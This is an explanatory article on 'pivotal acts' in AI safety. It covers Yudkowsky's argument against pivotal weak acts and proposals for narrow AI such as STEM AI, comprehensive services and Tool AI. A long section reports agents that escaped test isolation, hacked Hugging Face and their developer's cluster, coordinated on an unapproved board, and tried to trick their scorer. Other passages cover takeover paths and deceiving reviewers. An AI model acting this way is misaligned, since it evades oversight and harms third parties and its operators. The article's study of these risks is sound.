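# Pivotal acts, and whether narrow AI and human intelligence could achieve one without superintelligence

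## What a pivotal act is

In AI safety research, a pivotal act is an action that decisively raises humanity's chance of a good long-term future, usually by ending the period in which some developer could cause a catastrophe with advanced AI. The term comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In 2022 he argued that no AI weak enough to be safe could carry out such an act. Others think that specialised systems under human guidance might be able to.

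The concept responds to the problem that one developer can make its own AI safe and still leave most of the overall risk in place. In an invented example, ten developers can each build a powerful AI system, and each has an independent 5% chance of building one that destroys or disempowers humanity. The chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 40%. If one developer completely solves its own safety problem, the chance falls to 1 − 0.95<sup>9</sup>, or about 37%. The total is lower if the risks rise and fall together, but one developer's success still removes little of it. More developers also become able to build such systems as know-how spreads and computing gets cheaper.

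Writers on the subject use the term "acute risk period" for the time this situation lasts. Ending it requires somebody to change what the other developers can do, or how likely they are to do it well, so a project does not end it just by being safe itself.

### The definition

Yudkowsky described the term in 2015 on Arbital, a website for explaining technical subjects. Arbital's *Pivotal act* uses the term for "actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later". The long time span excludes most good deeds, even very good ones, because their effects don't last that long, whereas the survival of civilisation would still matter. The counterpart is an existential catastrophe, which makes a large negative difference a billion years later, and "astronomically significant event" covers both.

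Nobody can measure effects a billion years out, so in practice people use another definition from the same page, that a pivotal act upsets the gameboard, meaning it settles a win or drastically raises the probability of one. Yudkowsky counts a machine that runs human researchers as very fast software, even though those researchers would still have the whole safety problem to solve.

Since late 2021, the term "pivotal" has referred only to good events. Before then it also covered disasters, so an AI taking over the universe and an invention that prevented this were both pivotal events. This left researchers without a precise word for the good events alone. It also confused the question of how hard the easiest pivotal act is, because destroying the world may be much easier than saving it.

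The term "pivotal act" became popular in the same weeks that its meaning changed, so readers of the older literature need to keep the date in mind. Raemon (2022), in *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, recalls hearing the term only from 2020 and attributes its rapid spread to a series of conversations that MIRI released in 2021. One of them, a debate between Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Richard Ngo on the difficulty of the safety problem, is dated 15 November 2021 in *Pivotal Acts*, LessWrong's index of posts on the topic.

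### Why Yudkowsky guards the term

Yudkowsky calls "pivotal act" a guarded term. According to a companion page, *Guarded definition*, people guard a term when they expect pressure to stretch it, and stretching it after that is unusually discourteous. In the page's example, Alice argues that her study of supermarkets concerns natural selection, because shoppers are natural objects that select food, and that a programme on evolutionary biology should therefore fund it. Bob and his fellow biologists give up the phrase and adopt "ecologically natural selection" for birds that breed in the wild. If Alice then stretches the new phrase to cover supermarkets too, the biologists are left without a term for their own subject.

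In AI safety, the pressure comes partly from money. A funder who fears that AI will wipe out humanity might offer grants to prevent it. It is much easier to finish a paper on truck drivers losing their jobs to self-driving lorries than to work out how to make a smarter-than-human AI safe. The applicant can still argue that the paper is relevant, because unemployment slows the economy, a slow economy makes countries more hostile, and hostile countries find it harder to avoid an AI arms race. Even if each step is true, money meant to prevent extinction has gone to a study of the labour market, which Yudkowsky describes as a bait and switch.

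Raemon also objects to a subtler problem, stretching "pivotal act" to cover anything that delays general AI by a few years or decades. According to a reply under the post, an act that gains six years qualifies if someone has a plan that secures a good outcome provided humanity survives six more years. An act also qualifies if it gains as much time as the problem turns out to need, but a delay with no plan for the extra time only postpones the catastrophe.

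### Two tests

To distinguish pivotal acts from merely useful ones, Yudkowsky compares AI development to dealing from a deck of cards. Red aces are superintelligences that turn out well, black aces are superintelligences that turn out badly, and the many other cards are ordinary AI systems such as chess programs, voice assistants and trading software. The dealer keeps dealing until an ace appears or some other card stops the game.

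If a shuffled deck holds *r* red aces and *b* black ones, the chance that the first ace dealt is red is *r*/(*r* + *b*), however many other cards are in the deck. This is Yudkowsky's answer to people who expect companies to build voice assistants because consumers want those and not general AI. Companies may well do so, but the dealing continues, and another thousand voice assistants don't change the odds. Dealing 1% more slowly doesn't change them either.

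An act that raises the chance of superintelligence turning out well from 10% to 90% is pivotal, even though it doesn't settle the outcome. By Yudkowsky's account, raising that chance from 50% to 51% is highly desirable but not pivotal. An act that permanently prevents superintelligence is astronomically significant, though perhaps not good, since it also rules out the beneficial kind.

Yudkowsky doesn't say how large a gain, between one point and eighty, makes an act pivotal. Forty gains of one point each would also take a deck from 50% to 90% without any pivotal card. This is close to what Andrew Critch has in mind in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, where he prefers many acts by many institutions to one world-changing act.

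Yudkowsky's other test is meant to catch a step found in many weak arguments for a project's importance, in which the project contributes to what he calls a large pool of good things that has many other inputs. His main example is a heavily restricted AI that only finds machine-checkable proofs of theorems chosen in advance. It would advance mathematics, which is useful for making AI safe, but it would be one of many contributions to mathematics, and the danger from AI would be unchanged. Applying the test means asking what would have happened without the project and how much of the final result depends on it. The fast software researchers pass because they would not exist without the machine.

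Such a verdict depends on the uses people have thought of so far. Yudkowsky adds that MIRI would reclassify the theorem-prover as a high priority if somebody found a use for it that put the world on a direct path to safety.

### What counts and what does not

Arbital also has lists of examples, which show where Yudkowsky draws the line in practice.

| Verdict | Examples |
|---|---|
| Potential pivotal acts | Enhancing human intelligence until the best enhanced people are significantly and qualitatively smarter than the smartest unenhanced ones; uploading people (running their minds as software) at speeds closer to an AI's; preventing all hostile superintelligences from arising; nanotechnology that gives its operators a direct route to one of these |
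| Borderline | A unified world government with a powerful regime for monitoring dangerous technologies; widely used gene therapy that brings everyone up to an IQ of at least 120 |
| Not astronomically significant | Curing cancer; proving the Riemann Hypothesis; a very expensive gain of 5 IQ points that is unreliable in anyone of high intelligence to begin with; a stock-market profit of a billion dollars; self-driving cars that put professional drivers out of work |

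Every row involves human enhancement, and the rows differ only in how strong it is and how many people it reaches. Yudkowsky gives no reason for the ranking, but the obvious one is that a very hard research problem may depend on the ablest people working on it. Giving people of ordinary ability five more IQ points would not help with that. A universal minimum of 120 would greatly increase the number of competent researchers, but it would not produce anyone beyond the present human range.

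It is harder to explain why a world government that monitors dangerous technology is only borderline. Its purpose would be to prevent hostile superintelligence, and such prevention is on the top list even though it is only temporary in what Yudkowsky calls the nice case. The reason may be that the top list assumes prevention succeeds, while a government with inspectors might fail.

Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that a mathematician had used Anthropic's AI model Claude to produce a machine-checked proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The example is therefore no longer hypothetical, but it is still not a pivotal act, because a theorem about primes does not stop anyone from building a dangerous system.

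No entry on the top list relies on narrow AI. Every entry except human enhancement assumes what Yudkowsky calls a limited Task AGI, a general AI that its operators confine to particular jobs.

### Narrow, general and superintelligent AI

A narrow AI can act competently in only one domain, though it may far surpass any human there. The standard example is the chess computer Deep Blue. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) notes that the best chess program could not find its way to city hall, and that a self-driving car could not submit a valid chess move even with the board in full view of its camera. The paper's account of narrow AI draws partly on the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who wrote in 2005 of systems that perform a specific function "at human levels or better".

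General AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), can learn and do most of the intellectual work that humans can. Superintelligence greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual domains. This definition of superintelligence follows the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book.

Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its operators intend. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead so large that one actor can impose its will on all the others. A developer would need something close to this advantage to shut down every rival project with its AI. A clinic's discovery of how to produce much smarter people might also be pivotal, but the clinic wouldn't need such a lead to make it.

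People arguing about whether a system is "weak" or "limited" often conflate power, breadth and agency. Power is the size of the effects a system can cause, given its skill and access to the world. Breadth is the range of domains in which it is competent. Agency is the extent to which it pursues goals over time by choosing its own actions.

An AI system's breadth, agency and impact can vary separately. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, but its moves affected only the game. A chatbot that only answers questions has great breadth and little agency. A self-driving car has more agency than the chatbot, since it chooses its own actions throughout a trip, but very little breadth. A program that designed viruses on request would be narrow and pursue no goals, but a malicious user could use it to kill millions of people.

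The virus designer shows why narrowness alone does not make a system safe. A system is passively safe if it lacks the power to do great harm, whatever its goals or design. A pivotal weak act would be a pivotal act carried out with a passively safe AI. Yudkowsky denies that any such act exists. Someone could accept this and still hope for a system with great power in one domain but too little breadth or agency to turn that power against its operators. Such a system would not be passively safe, so the case for its safety would need a separate argument.

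Chilson and Schwitzgebel, both philosophers, object to the sequence of narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. They argue that there are very many possible goals and environments and no neutral way to weight them, so one formula might give a system an intelligence of 3.56 while an equally plausible one would give a very different number. On this view, every intelligence is narrow in some respects and general in others, with no sharp break between the two. They expect AI to remain "strange", superhuman at some tasks and subhuman at others, with occasional errors that few people would make.

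The objection counts against treating the three terms as levels on a single scale, but they are still useful if one says which tasks a system is narrow or general about. It also offers some hope to those who want a limited AI. If abilities do not rise together, a system could be superb at the task that a pivotal act requires and poor at deceiving or outmanoeuvring people. But for the same reason, it is hard to be sure that a system is weak. Chilson and Schwitzgebel warn against inferring broad abilities from one good test result, or a lack of them from one absurd mistake. A system that fails at simple counting may still be dangerously capable at other tasks.

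### The question for a limited AI

On Arbital, Yudkowsky frames the general problem of limited AI as finding a pivotal act such that an AI that does that act, and not certain other things, is much safer to build.

Building a safe system is easy if it doesn't also have to be pivotal. Google Maps is safe in the relevant sense, and so is a rock with "2 + 2 = 4" painted on it, but neither will end the acute risk period. (Yudkowsky anticipates the reply that Google Maps helps researchers drive to work faster, and refers anyone who makes it to the page on guarded definitions.) He gives two reasons why building a system that is both safe and pivotal is hard. First, most interesting tasks turn out to require general cognitive abilities, so a system intended to be limited may need broad abilities. Second, many interesting goals can be pursued safely only by a system that has identified what people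 value, which can be arbitrarily complicated. For example, an order to prevent all hostile superintelligences doesn't specify how much damage to everything else is acceptable.

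## The argument that no safely weak AI can do it

Yudkowsky argued against pivotal weak acts in "AGI Ruin", a 2022 list of 43 reasons he expected advanced AI to kill everyone. People kept asking him why developers couldn't use AI for some harmless-sounding job instead. He replied that such a job sometimes takes powerful thinking that isn't passively safe, but more often it is safe and leaves every rival free to keep developing AI. He compared the safe jobs to building a sponge, which is very passively safe but doesn't stop Facebook's AI research group, his usual example of a rival, from destroying the world six months later.

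### The four premises

The argument runs through points 5, 6, 7 and 9 of the list, with help from point 4 on how fast rivals catch up. It has four premises:

1. Rivals follow the leader within months or a few years, so a pivotal act has to stop all of them.
2. People cannot do this now, because the developers they would have to stop are about as able as they are and would resist.
3. The AI must therefore supply thinking that people lack.
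4. Thinking that powerful is not passively safe.

It follows that no pivotal weak act exists.

Anyone who proposes a pivotal act then faces a dilemma. If people could carry it out with the abilities they already have, the proposer has to explain why they haven't. If they couldn't, the AI would be doing something that people were not close to working out for themselves, and a system that can do that can also do great harm. Yudkowsky compares such a system to a nuclear reactor core, which stays safe only while its engineers maintain the features that keep it from melting down.

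Lowering the standard of safety doesn't help much. Yudkowsky would accept an AI that carried out a pivotal task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, but he says nobody knows how to meet even that standard.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who believes in pivotal weak acts has to reject at least one of them. They could argue that political will might change, so that the other developers no longer resist; that people might lack only the quantity or speed of ordinary thinking, rather than a better kind; or that danger might come from an AI's breadth and agency rather than its power. Later sections examine these possibilities through the routes that people have proposed.

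### "Burn all GPUs"

Yudkowsky's standard example of a pivotal act is to burn all GPUs, the graphics processing units on which developers train and run most AI systems. He imagines an AI designing microscopic machines that spread across the Earth, find the chips and melt them. Without the chips, nobody could build a dangerous AI for some time.

He doesn't propose that anyone do this. He expects every workable pivotal act to be outside what people can respectably discuss in politics, so he picked one he can honestly disown. He uses the example to gauge how powerful an AI would need to be to keep others from destroying the world, and calls it a mild overestimate. If it weren't an overestimate, burning GPUs would be the easiest pivotal act, and he would have to recommend it. Burning GPUs is harder than necessary because the machines would have to move through a complicated open environment without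 hurting people or damaging vital infrastructure.

He also uses the example as a quick test of AI safety proposals, asking how each would align a system able to shut down all the GPUs in the world. Often the proposal turns out to cover only systems too weak to do that, or the system it describes would be very hard to align.

Melting the chips would not be enough. When another participant in an online discussion predicted that the nearest government would arrest the team and seize its AI, Yudkowsky agreed that he couldn't see how a team would realistically get into a position to act. He added that the difficulty of a pivotal act includes whatever the team must do to stop things from falling apart afterwards. He also pointed out that machines able to find and melt every GPU could melt other things, or credibly threaten to. A misaligned AI could use that ability against its operators.

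Yudkowsky said in that discussion that he could see an easier act, but he didn't describe it, so readers can't check how mild an overestimate the measure is. In *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*, a post from 2022, eight safety researchers at the AI company DeepMind commented anonymously on his list. The post names how powerful a system or plan must be to save the world as one of the main sources of the disagreements.

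### How closely rivals follow

Yudkowsky estimates that two years after the leading developer can destroy the world, five others will be able to. GPUs are everywhere, and researchers keep improving and publishing the algorithms. He argues that if all the leading developers held back together, they would only postpone the danger unless progress in both hardware and software stopped worldwide.

The argument assumes that no developer can keep a large lead. A team might have an unpublished insight, practical know-how that outsiders can't easily copy, or far more money and computing power than anyone else. Competitors sometimes arrive together, as when several groups produced text-to-image programs at around the same time, but other inventions went unmade for decades although anyone could have made them. Even a ten-year lead would run out, though, so it would allow a slower pivotal act without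 removing the need for one.

Recent evidence favours a short lead. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes models that broke into another company's computers, and predicts that many models from other developers, including open-source ones, will soon have comparable abilities. OpenAI had an obvious motive to present its own problem as one shared by all developers, but the forecast fits the pattern Yudkowsky expected.

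The second half of the premise, that the act must stop all rivals, is more open to dispute. It is stricter than the definition of a pivotal act, which only requires a drastic improvement in humanity's odds. Arbital's list of potential pivotal acts includes making people much more intelligent, which would not directly stop any developer. Under Yudkowsky's premise, it would count only if the enhanced people stopped all rivals before one caused a catastrophe.

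Several of the DeepMind researchers conditionally accept that no pivotal weak act exists. One agrees if the act has to prevent any other general AI from coming into existence. Another agrees if "pivotal act" means a single powerful move that upsets the gameboard. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch similarly endorses Yudkowsky's passage on pivotal weak acts but still prefers a process spread over many actors. So a reader can accept the argument about single acts and still expect weak AI to help end the acute risk period.

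### Whether people could do it without AI

Yudkowsky thinks that people can't stop AI developers because developers can resist, for example by hiring lawyers or moving their laboratories abroad. Curing a disease is also hard, but it doesn't involve an opponent who plans countermeasures. A group of people trying to outmanoeuvre others of equal ability has no reason to expect a decisive win.

But people can change their minds. If the governments and companies that matter all wanted to stop, much less power would be necessary because nobody would have to overpower them. One participant in a 2022 question-and-answer thread on AI safety asked whether anyone had really tried hundreds of conversations, pleas and bargains with influential people before concluding that microscopic robots were the logical next step.

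Another participant listed the obstacles:

- AI brings large benefits, so giving it up is costly.
- The competitors are in several countries, and founders can always start new companies.
- Cheating pays well and is hard to detect.
- Nobody knows exactly which research is dangerous, so even people who accept the risk may think that their own work is harmless.
- There may be little time. Chemists warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons could destroy the ozone layer, and governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol to restrict them thirteen years later.

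These obstacles make agreement unlikely, but they don't show that only a superhuman AI could overcome them. The DeepMind researchers were divided on this. One thought that worldwide cooperation would be very difficult, but that cooperation between Western laboratories was feasible and might be enough. Another expected that narrow AI could help people cooperate. A third thought that people, alone or with help from narrow AI, could end the acute risk period without any AI system having dangerous capabilities.

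OpenAI's response to the 2026 break-in, which included delaying the training of its most advanced models, is a small example of a developer becoming more willing to slow down. But OpenAI's own agents had caused damage, and Yudkowsky's premise concerns every developer, including those that have had no such shock.

If political will were enough by itself, people could stop building dangerous AI without any AI's help. A pivotal weak act is more interesting where governments are willing to stop but lack something modest, such as an easy way to check that everyone is keeping an agreement. A weak AI might provide that, because the governments would enforce the agreement themselves.

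### Better thinking or more of it

Yudkowsky argues that because people can't stop their rivals, the AI must think of things people couldn't. This overlooks tasks that people know how to do but can't finish in time.

Suppose an act required a hundred million hours of competent, unremarkable work checking software. At 2,000 hours a year each, a thousand specialists would need fifty years. They are capable of the work, but if rivals were only two years behind, they would finish far too late. An AI no more skilled than the specialists could finish in time if it ran fast enough or in enough copies.

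Yudkowsky's own account of the alignment problem gives this opening some support. He says human scientists could solve the problem with a hundred years and unlimited retries, but they lack the time and the chance to survive their mistakes. Faster thinking would supply the time but not the retries, because a researcher who thinks a thousand times faster still gets only one attempt at an experiment that kills everyone if it fails.

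A larger quantity of thinking isn't necessarily safe either. A hundred thousand ordinary programmers who never slept and all worked on the same target could do a lot of damage, and so could that many copies of an AI no better than any one of them. Someone who hopes to use AI for quantity therefore has to show that the quantity is harmless, or give up passive safety and rely on controls.

### Whether power itself is dangerous

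Yudkowsky's last premise must be only about the kind of powerful thinking that a pivotal act requires, since Deep Blue was skilled at chess and still passively safe.

The premise also conflates the power of a pivotal act with the power of the AI behind it. A pivotal act has enormous effects by definition, but those effects needn't come from the AI alone. A program might produce a design that people then study, build and use, in which case most of the power to act would lie with the people and their factories. If danger requires a system that is competent in many domains and chooses its own actions, an AI that is brilliant at design but lacks those traits might be safe.

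One reply places the danger in the plan itself, whether or not the AI that produced it has goals of its own. It claims that a plan picked at random from all those that would succeed in inventing high-speed uploading (also called whole brain emulation) would almost certainly kill everyone if carried out. Most plans that achieve something so hard also involve gathering resources and removing possible obstacles, and people are both resources and possible obstacles.

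The thought experiment shows that a plan can be lethal without an agent behind it. It is weaker evidence about real systems, because no developer draws plans at random. People who use the argument concede that plans from a civilisation of brilliant humans would be much safer, so they have to argue that present training methods lead to something closer to the random draw. Yudkowsky also claims that skill at the tasks developers want spreads to tasks they don't want, and that training in a safe environment won't carry over to an act of this size. Both claims matter for whether anyone can keep a powerful AI narrow.

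The 2022 question-and-answer thread contains another argument for the premise. A pivotal act must disrupt the plans of other laboratories, which have large resources to defend them. The AI's operators are also a laboratory with plans, so an AI that can defeat the other laboratories' defences can probably defeat its operators' defences too. At the least, it could take control of the data centre it runs in. This might not end the world directly, but the system would not be passively safe.

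The argument is strong for any act that works by overpowering people, such as burning GPUs. It isn't conclusive even for those acts, because operators have advantages over their own AI that rivals don't have. They can restrict its inputs, reset it and switch off its hardware. The argument is also weak for acts that don't require getting past anyone's defences. A program that helped a clinic find treatments for enhancing intelligence would not be able to break into a data centre as a result.

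### What a failed search can show

Yudkowsky observes that nobody in his field has managed to name a pivotal weak act, and he says this is because none exists. In the same thread, a critic objected that it is hard to prove a negative. People have also failed to find many things that were later discovered.

A failed search for a pivotal weak act is stronger evidence that none exists if the search was likely to find one. Suppose someone starts with even odds that such an act exists, and let *s* be the chance that public discussion would have revealed it by now if it did. After the search fails, the probability that one exists is (1 − *s*)/(2 − *s*). This is about 9% if *s* is 90%, but about 41% if *s* is 30%, which is only a little below the original 50%.

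There are good reasons to think *s* is low. Someone with a workable idea might keep it secret, because publishing it would alert the people it was meant to stop. The idea might also be too shocking to discuss in public. The people searching knew one another's work and shared many assumptions, so a hundred of them could have overlooked the same thing.

The reply is that Yudkowsky doesn't rely on the failed search alone. He argues that changing the world enough to stop every other developer takes a lot of power, and that there was never any reason to expect a safe way of doing it. These premises lower the odds that a safe way exists, before anyone has looked for one. Someone who starts at 5% instead of 50%, and gives public discussion only a 30% chance of finding a safe way if one exists, ends up below 4% after the search fails. Almost all of their confidence that there is no safe way comes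 from the premises, so anyone who doubts the premises should give the failed search little weight.

### The July 2026 break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software. It had tried to isolate the AI agents (models that carry out tasks by choosing their own actions) from the internet, but they reached it anyway and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI reported that the agents ran programs on dozens of Hugging Face servers, took full control of one and obtained a limited amount of private data. The agents later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI describes the main model involved as highly capable and comparable in scale to its GPT-5.6 Sol, but doesn't claim that it was superintelligent.

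Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent a total of six days at OpenAI examining the agents' behaviour for the research organisations METR and Redwood Research (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). Greenblatt (2026) wrote in a summary of the findings that about 1,200 agents used an unapproved message board and 700 of them joined the attack. Their most common reason was to find out how their test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it, but the attack did not improve their scores.

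OpenAI asked the outside investigators to look only at events from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The breach of OpenAI's own cluster came later, so the evidence for it is the company's account.

This bears on Yudkowsky's last premise. Let *D* be the lowest level of ability at which an unrestrained, misaligned AI could do great harm, and *P* the lowest level at which an AI could carry out a pivotal act. A pivotal weak act is possible only if *P* is below *D*. The incident is evidence that *D* is fairly low for general-purpose agents, which makes such an act less likely. The incident also fits the argument about operators' defences, since the agents broke into an outside company and then into their own developer's systems.

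The harm in July was limited, so the incident doesn't prove that these models had reached *D*. OpenAI had also reduced the safeguards for the test, and its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) maintains that the guardrails on its public products would have detected the activity as unsafe. That supports using guardrails, but a passively safe system wouldn't need them, so if these models are safe only behind working guardrails, they are more like Yudkowsky's reactor core than his sponge.

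The incident is much weaker evidence about *P*. Breaking into one company for several days is very different from stopping every AI developer in the world for years. The agents didn't hold what they had taken, and OpenAI began shutting down the tests once its monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July. Yudkowsky's examples of a dangerous level of intelligence include an AI that gets onto the internet without permission and builds something smarter than itself on the computers it can hack. These agents did get onto the internet without permission, but neither report describes them building a smarter AI.

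Cotra, in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a personal essay by one of the investigators, judged the attack to be more than halfway from the cheating known six months earlier to a full AI takeover. In the path she considers plausible, agents would first have to set up a hidden and lasting presence inside an AI company, then draw in newer models, weaken the company's monitoring and gradually gain control of its AI development, while governments and armed forces came to depend on the same systems. The July agents made little attempt at this, and the investigators found that they only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive humans. Seizing control may also be easier than protecting humanity, so even a successful takeover would not show that the AI could have carried out a pivotal act for its operators, and an AI may become dangerous well before it becomes useful for one.

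The models in the incident were broad, persistent and able to choose their own actions. A narrow program without agency might still be very good at one task but have very little ability to break into anything, and July's events didn't test this. They do count against the hope that large numbers of ordinary AI workers would be safe because no single worker is exceptional. OpenAI concluded that the agents may have achieved far more by pooling their work than any of them could have alone. Anyone who wanted thousands of such agents to do a hundred million hours of software checking would have to keep them from pooling their work on something else.

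## Whether powerful AI can be kept narrow

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were general-purpose systems. A narrow system, superb at one kind of work and incompetent at everything else, might supply the thinking a pivotal act requires without being able to deceive its operators or break into their computers. It wouldn't be passively safe, so its safety would have to come from the limits on its abilities.

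### What three designs restrict

In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger describes a design he calls STEM AI. Developers would train the system only on abstract problems in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. They would also use transparency tools, which reveal some of what happens inside a model, to check that it isn't processing anything about the outside world. The aim is a system with no model of human behaviour, since a system that can't predict how people will react is much worse at tricking them. Hubinger adds that a model that has to represent agents such as people is more likely to become an agent itself.

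Hubinger describes an indirect pivotal use for a STEM AI. It might develop nanotechnology that gives its owners a decisive strategic advantage, and they could then invest heavily in aligning other kinds of AI. The STEM AI couldn't help with that alignment work, because the work involves thinking about people. Hubinger warns that this could make the situation worse, because the new technology might make advanced AI much easier to build without improving anyone's understanding of how to make it safe. He also thinks the restriction to science could fail, because a model that considers only scientific problems could still create another model that considers other things.

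In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), K. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, proposes restricting what each AI system does without restricting what it knows. He calls this approach comprehensive AI services. His standard example is machine translation. A superb translator would need to know a lot of history, chemistry and psychology, but each job is only to turn one text into another, and nothing in the job rewards the system for changing the world. Developers can control what information each service receives, how large its model is and whether it remembers anything between jobs. They can also have independent services check one another's work. Under human direction, many such services could together do everything a general AI could, at a superhuman level.

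Drexler's pivotal use is what he calls an AI-stable world, in which defences are strong enough that a misaligned superintelligence can't take over. People would build it in roughly this order:

1. Some AI systems invent attacks while others design defences, in simulations that deliberately favour the attackers.
2. People build the winning defences with far more resources than the simulations suggest they need.
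3. They keep watch on anyone who could acquire threatening physical capabilities.
4. They use the defences to block those threats.

The plan assumes that the defenders have superhuman services before anyone has a hostile superintelligence, and that nobody stops them from preparing. Drexler acknowledges that the plan is only a sketch, that the same services would make dangerous agents easier to build, and that there is "no bright line" between the two.

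In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) proposes that nobody build AGI, which he defines as a system that combines high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. He considers systems with only one of these properties the least problematic. For example, an auction bidding program has autonomy, a small language model has generality, and the Go program AlphaGo has great ability in one domain. Systems with two of the properties are more useful and need careful management. He calls systems that lack at least one of the three Tool AI.

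In *Engineering the future*, the essay's chapter on such tools, Aguirre requires that people make the key decisions and that any autonomous part come with a stated probability of failure and a reason to believe it. He thinks tools could deliver almost everything people want from AI, though cures for diseases would take longer. He doesn't claim that a tool could carry out a pivotal act. In his plan, governments end the danger by using laws to prevent AGI, and the tools reduce what people give up by not having it.

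*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) makes a related proposal called "Scientist AI", a broadly capable system without agency that only estimates probabilities.

### A system that designs molecular machines

Nanotechnology is a good test case because Hubinger expects it to give a decisive advantage and Yudkowsky's GPU-burning example depends on it. Suppose a narrow system can design any molecular machine that physics allows. Given an exact specification, it returns the position of every atom and instructions for assembly. It models physics and chemistry, but not companies, governments or computers.

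Drexler describes how such a system could fit into a larger process. A conversational program discusses with engineers what they want and writes an informal description. Another program turns this into a technical specification. The core of the process then generates candidate designs, simulates and scores them, and tries again. Designs that pass further screening go to the people who will build them. Only the core needs superhuman skill at chemistry, and it receives no information about what the machine is for. But the conversational program needs wide knowledge of language and human concerns. With a STEM AI, people would have to do that program's work.

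The system's users would have to supply a great deal:

| People's task | What they must produce | What they must know that the system doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A reason to think the machine would end the acute risk period | How developers and governments would respond |
| Specification | An exact statement of what the machine must and must not do | Which objects matter, and what else resembles them |
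| Plan for use | Factories, a way to release the machines, and arrangements for afterwards | Logistics, law and politics |
| Check | Evidence that the design meets the specification and does nothing else | How the real world differs from the simulation |

Specifying which chips to destroy is harder than it looks. A GPU is chemically almost the same as the processor in a hospital ventilator, so a machine that dissolves silicon chips would kill patients. Engineers could tell it to dissolve only large chips that are running hot, which would spare the ventilator but destroy the GPUs in hospital scanners and miss every spare GPU sitting cold in a warehouse. Each correction requires more knowledge of the world. People would need to foresee every case to supply that knowledge, and a system that supplied it itself would no longer be narrow.

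People would also inhale the machines. To make them harmless in the lungs, the system would need a detailed model of human biochemistry, which is also what it would need to design a poison.

Checking the design is difficult even if the system has no goals. Suppose one candidate in a billion really works, and one in a million gets a perfect score because of a flaw in the simulation. A search through a billion candidates would then find about a thousand false successes for each real one. The engineers would need a second simulation that doesn't share the first one's flaws, followed by tests in a sealed laboratory.

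The way developers score the system during training also affects whether it gains by misleading reviewers. Suppose design A is worth 10 points if people build it and reviewers have a 50% chance of approving it, while design B is worth 6 points and has a 90% chance. If training rewards results in the world, B scores higher on average, by 5.4 points to 5, and the system can raise its score by making either design look safer than it is. Drexler would instead reward a proposal for how well it would work if people adopted it. A then scores 10 and B scores 6, and the system gains nothing by persuading anyone. This removes one incentive to deceive, although a design can still have dangers that nobody has noticed.

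The case becomes much easier if the machine never leaves the laboratory. Hubinger suggests pointing a STEM AI at whole brain emulation, which might, for example, mean designing an instrument for scanning preserved brain tissue. The specification would be short, the tests would be easy to run, and nobody would be trying to defeat the instrument. But a scanner wouldn't by itself stop any AI developer. People would still have to turn the scans into working minds, and those minds would have to do something pivotal. A narrow system is easier to specify and test when its product is only an early step towards the pivotal act, but then people have to do more of the act themselves.

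### Whether skills stay inside their domain

In point 8 of his 2022 list, Yudkowsky objects that the algorithms that solve the problems developers care about also solve problems they would rather leave unsolved. A system that can drive red cars can also drive blue ones, because the skills are the same. By the same reasoning, a system that can design a machine to dissolve computer chips can design one to dissolve something else.

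Research on medicines supports him. Urbina and colleagues (2022), in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*, took a program that designed drug molecules and normally penalised predicted toxicity, and changed it to reward toxicity instead. In less than six hours it proposed 40,000 molecules, including the nerve agent VX and other known chemical weapons. The researchers didn't make any of them. Like the imagined virus designer, the program was narrow and had no goals, but a poisoner could have misused it.

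A limit drawn inside a domain, such as "medicines but not poisons", is unlikely to hold, because both sides of it take much the same skills, as driving a red car and driving a blue one do. Limits between distant domains are more plausible, since talking a guard into opening a door takes very different skills from predicting how a molecule folds. The molecular designer is hard to classify because it begins in chemistry, far from deception and computer intrusion, but every correction to its specification adds knowledge about people and their machines.

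*Tools want to become agents* describes an additional problem with planning systems. If a controller asks a tool for the best plan to achieve some goal with the controller's own resources, those resources include the tool itself. The tool may be cleverer than anyone on the staff, so the best plan may be to put it in charge. This argument applies to a system that plans the whole pivotal act, but only weakly to one that receives a chemical specification and returns a design. That is a reason to leave the overall plan to people.

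Developers can also limit a model by leaving dangerous material out of its training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out text related to biological weapons, then trained language models of 6.9 billion parameters, small by current standards. The models remained poor at the subject even after 10,000 further training steps on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of such text. Filtering didn't weaken their other abilities, and it protected much better than training a finished model to refuse or forget.

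However, the filtered models could still use the missing information when it appeared in the prompt. Because they could still read and reason, a search engine would restore much of what the filter removed. A more capable model might also work out the missing facts from related science. Filtering is therefore more promising for a system that receives only specifications and has no access to outside text. Even then, developers would have to remove nearly everything about people, and most scientific writing mentions people. Hubinger's restriction to abstract problems avoids this by giving up most of the text that has made language models capable.

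### Acts that nobody can practise

AlphaFold, developed by the AI company DeepMind, is a strong example of a powerful narrow system. It predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from the sequence of its building blocks, but it can't hold a conversation. In a 2020 assessment, AlphaFold 2's predictions for many proteins were about as accurate as laboratory measurements. Yudkowsky recalls critics who doubted that even a superintelligence could predict protein structures, and says he has heard that doubt less often since AlphaFold 2.

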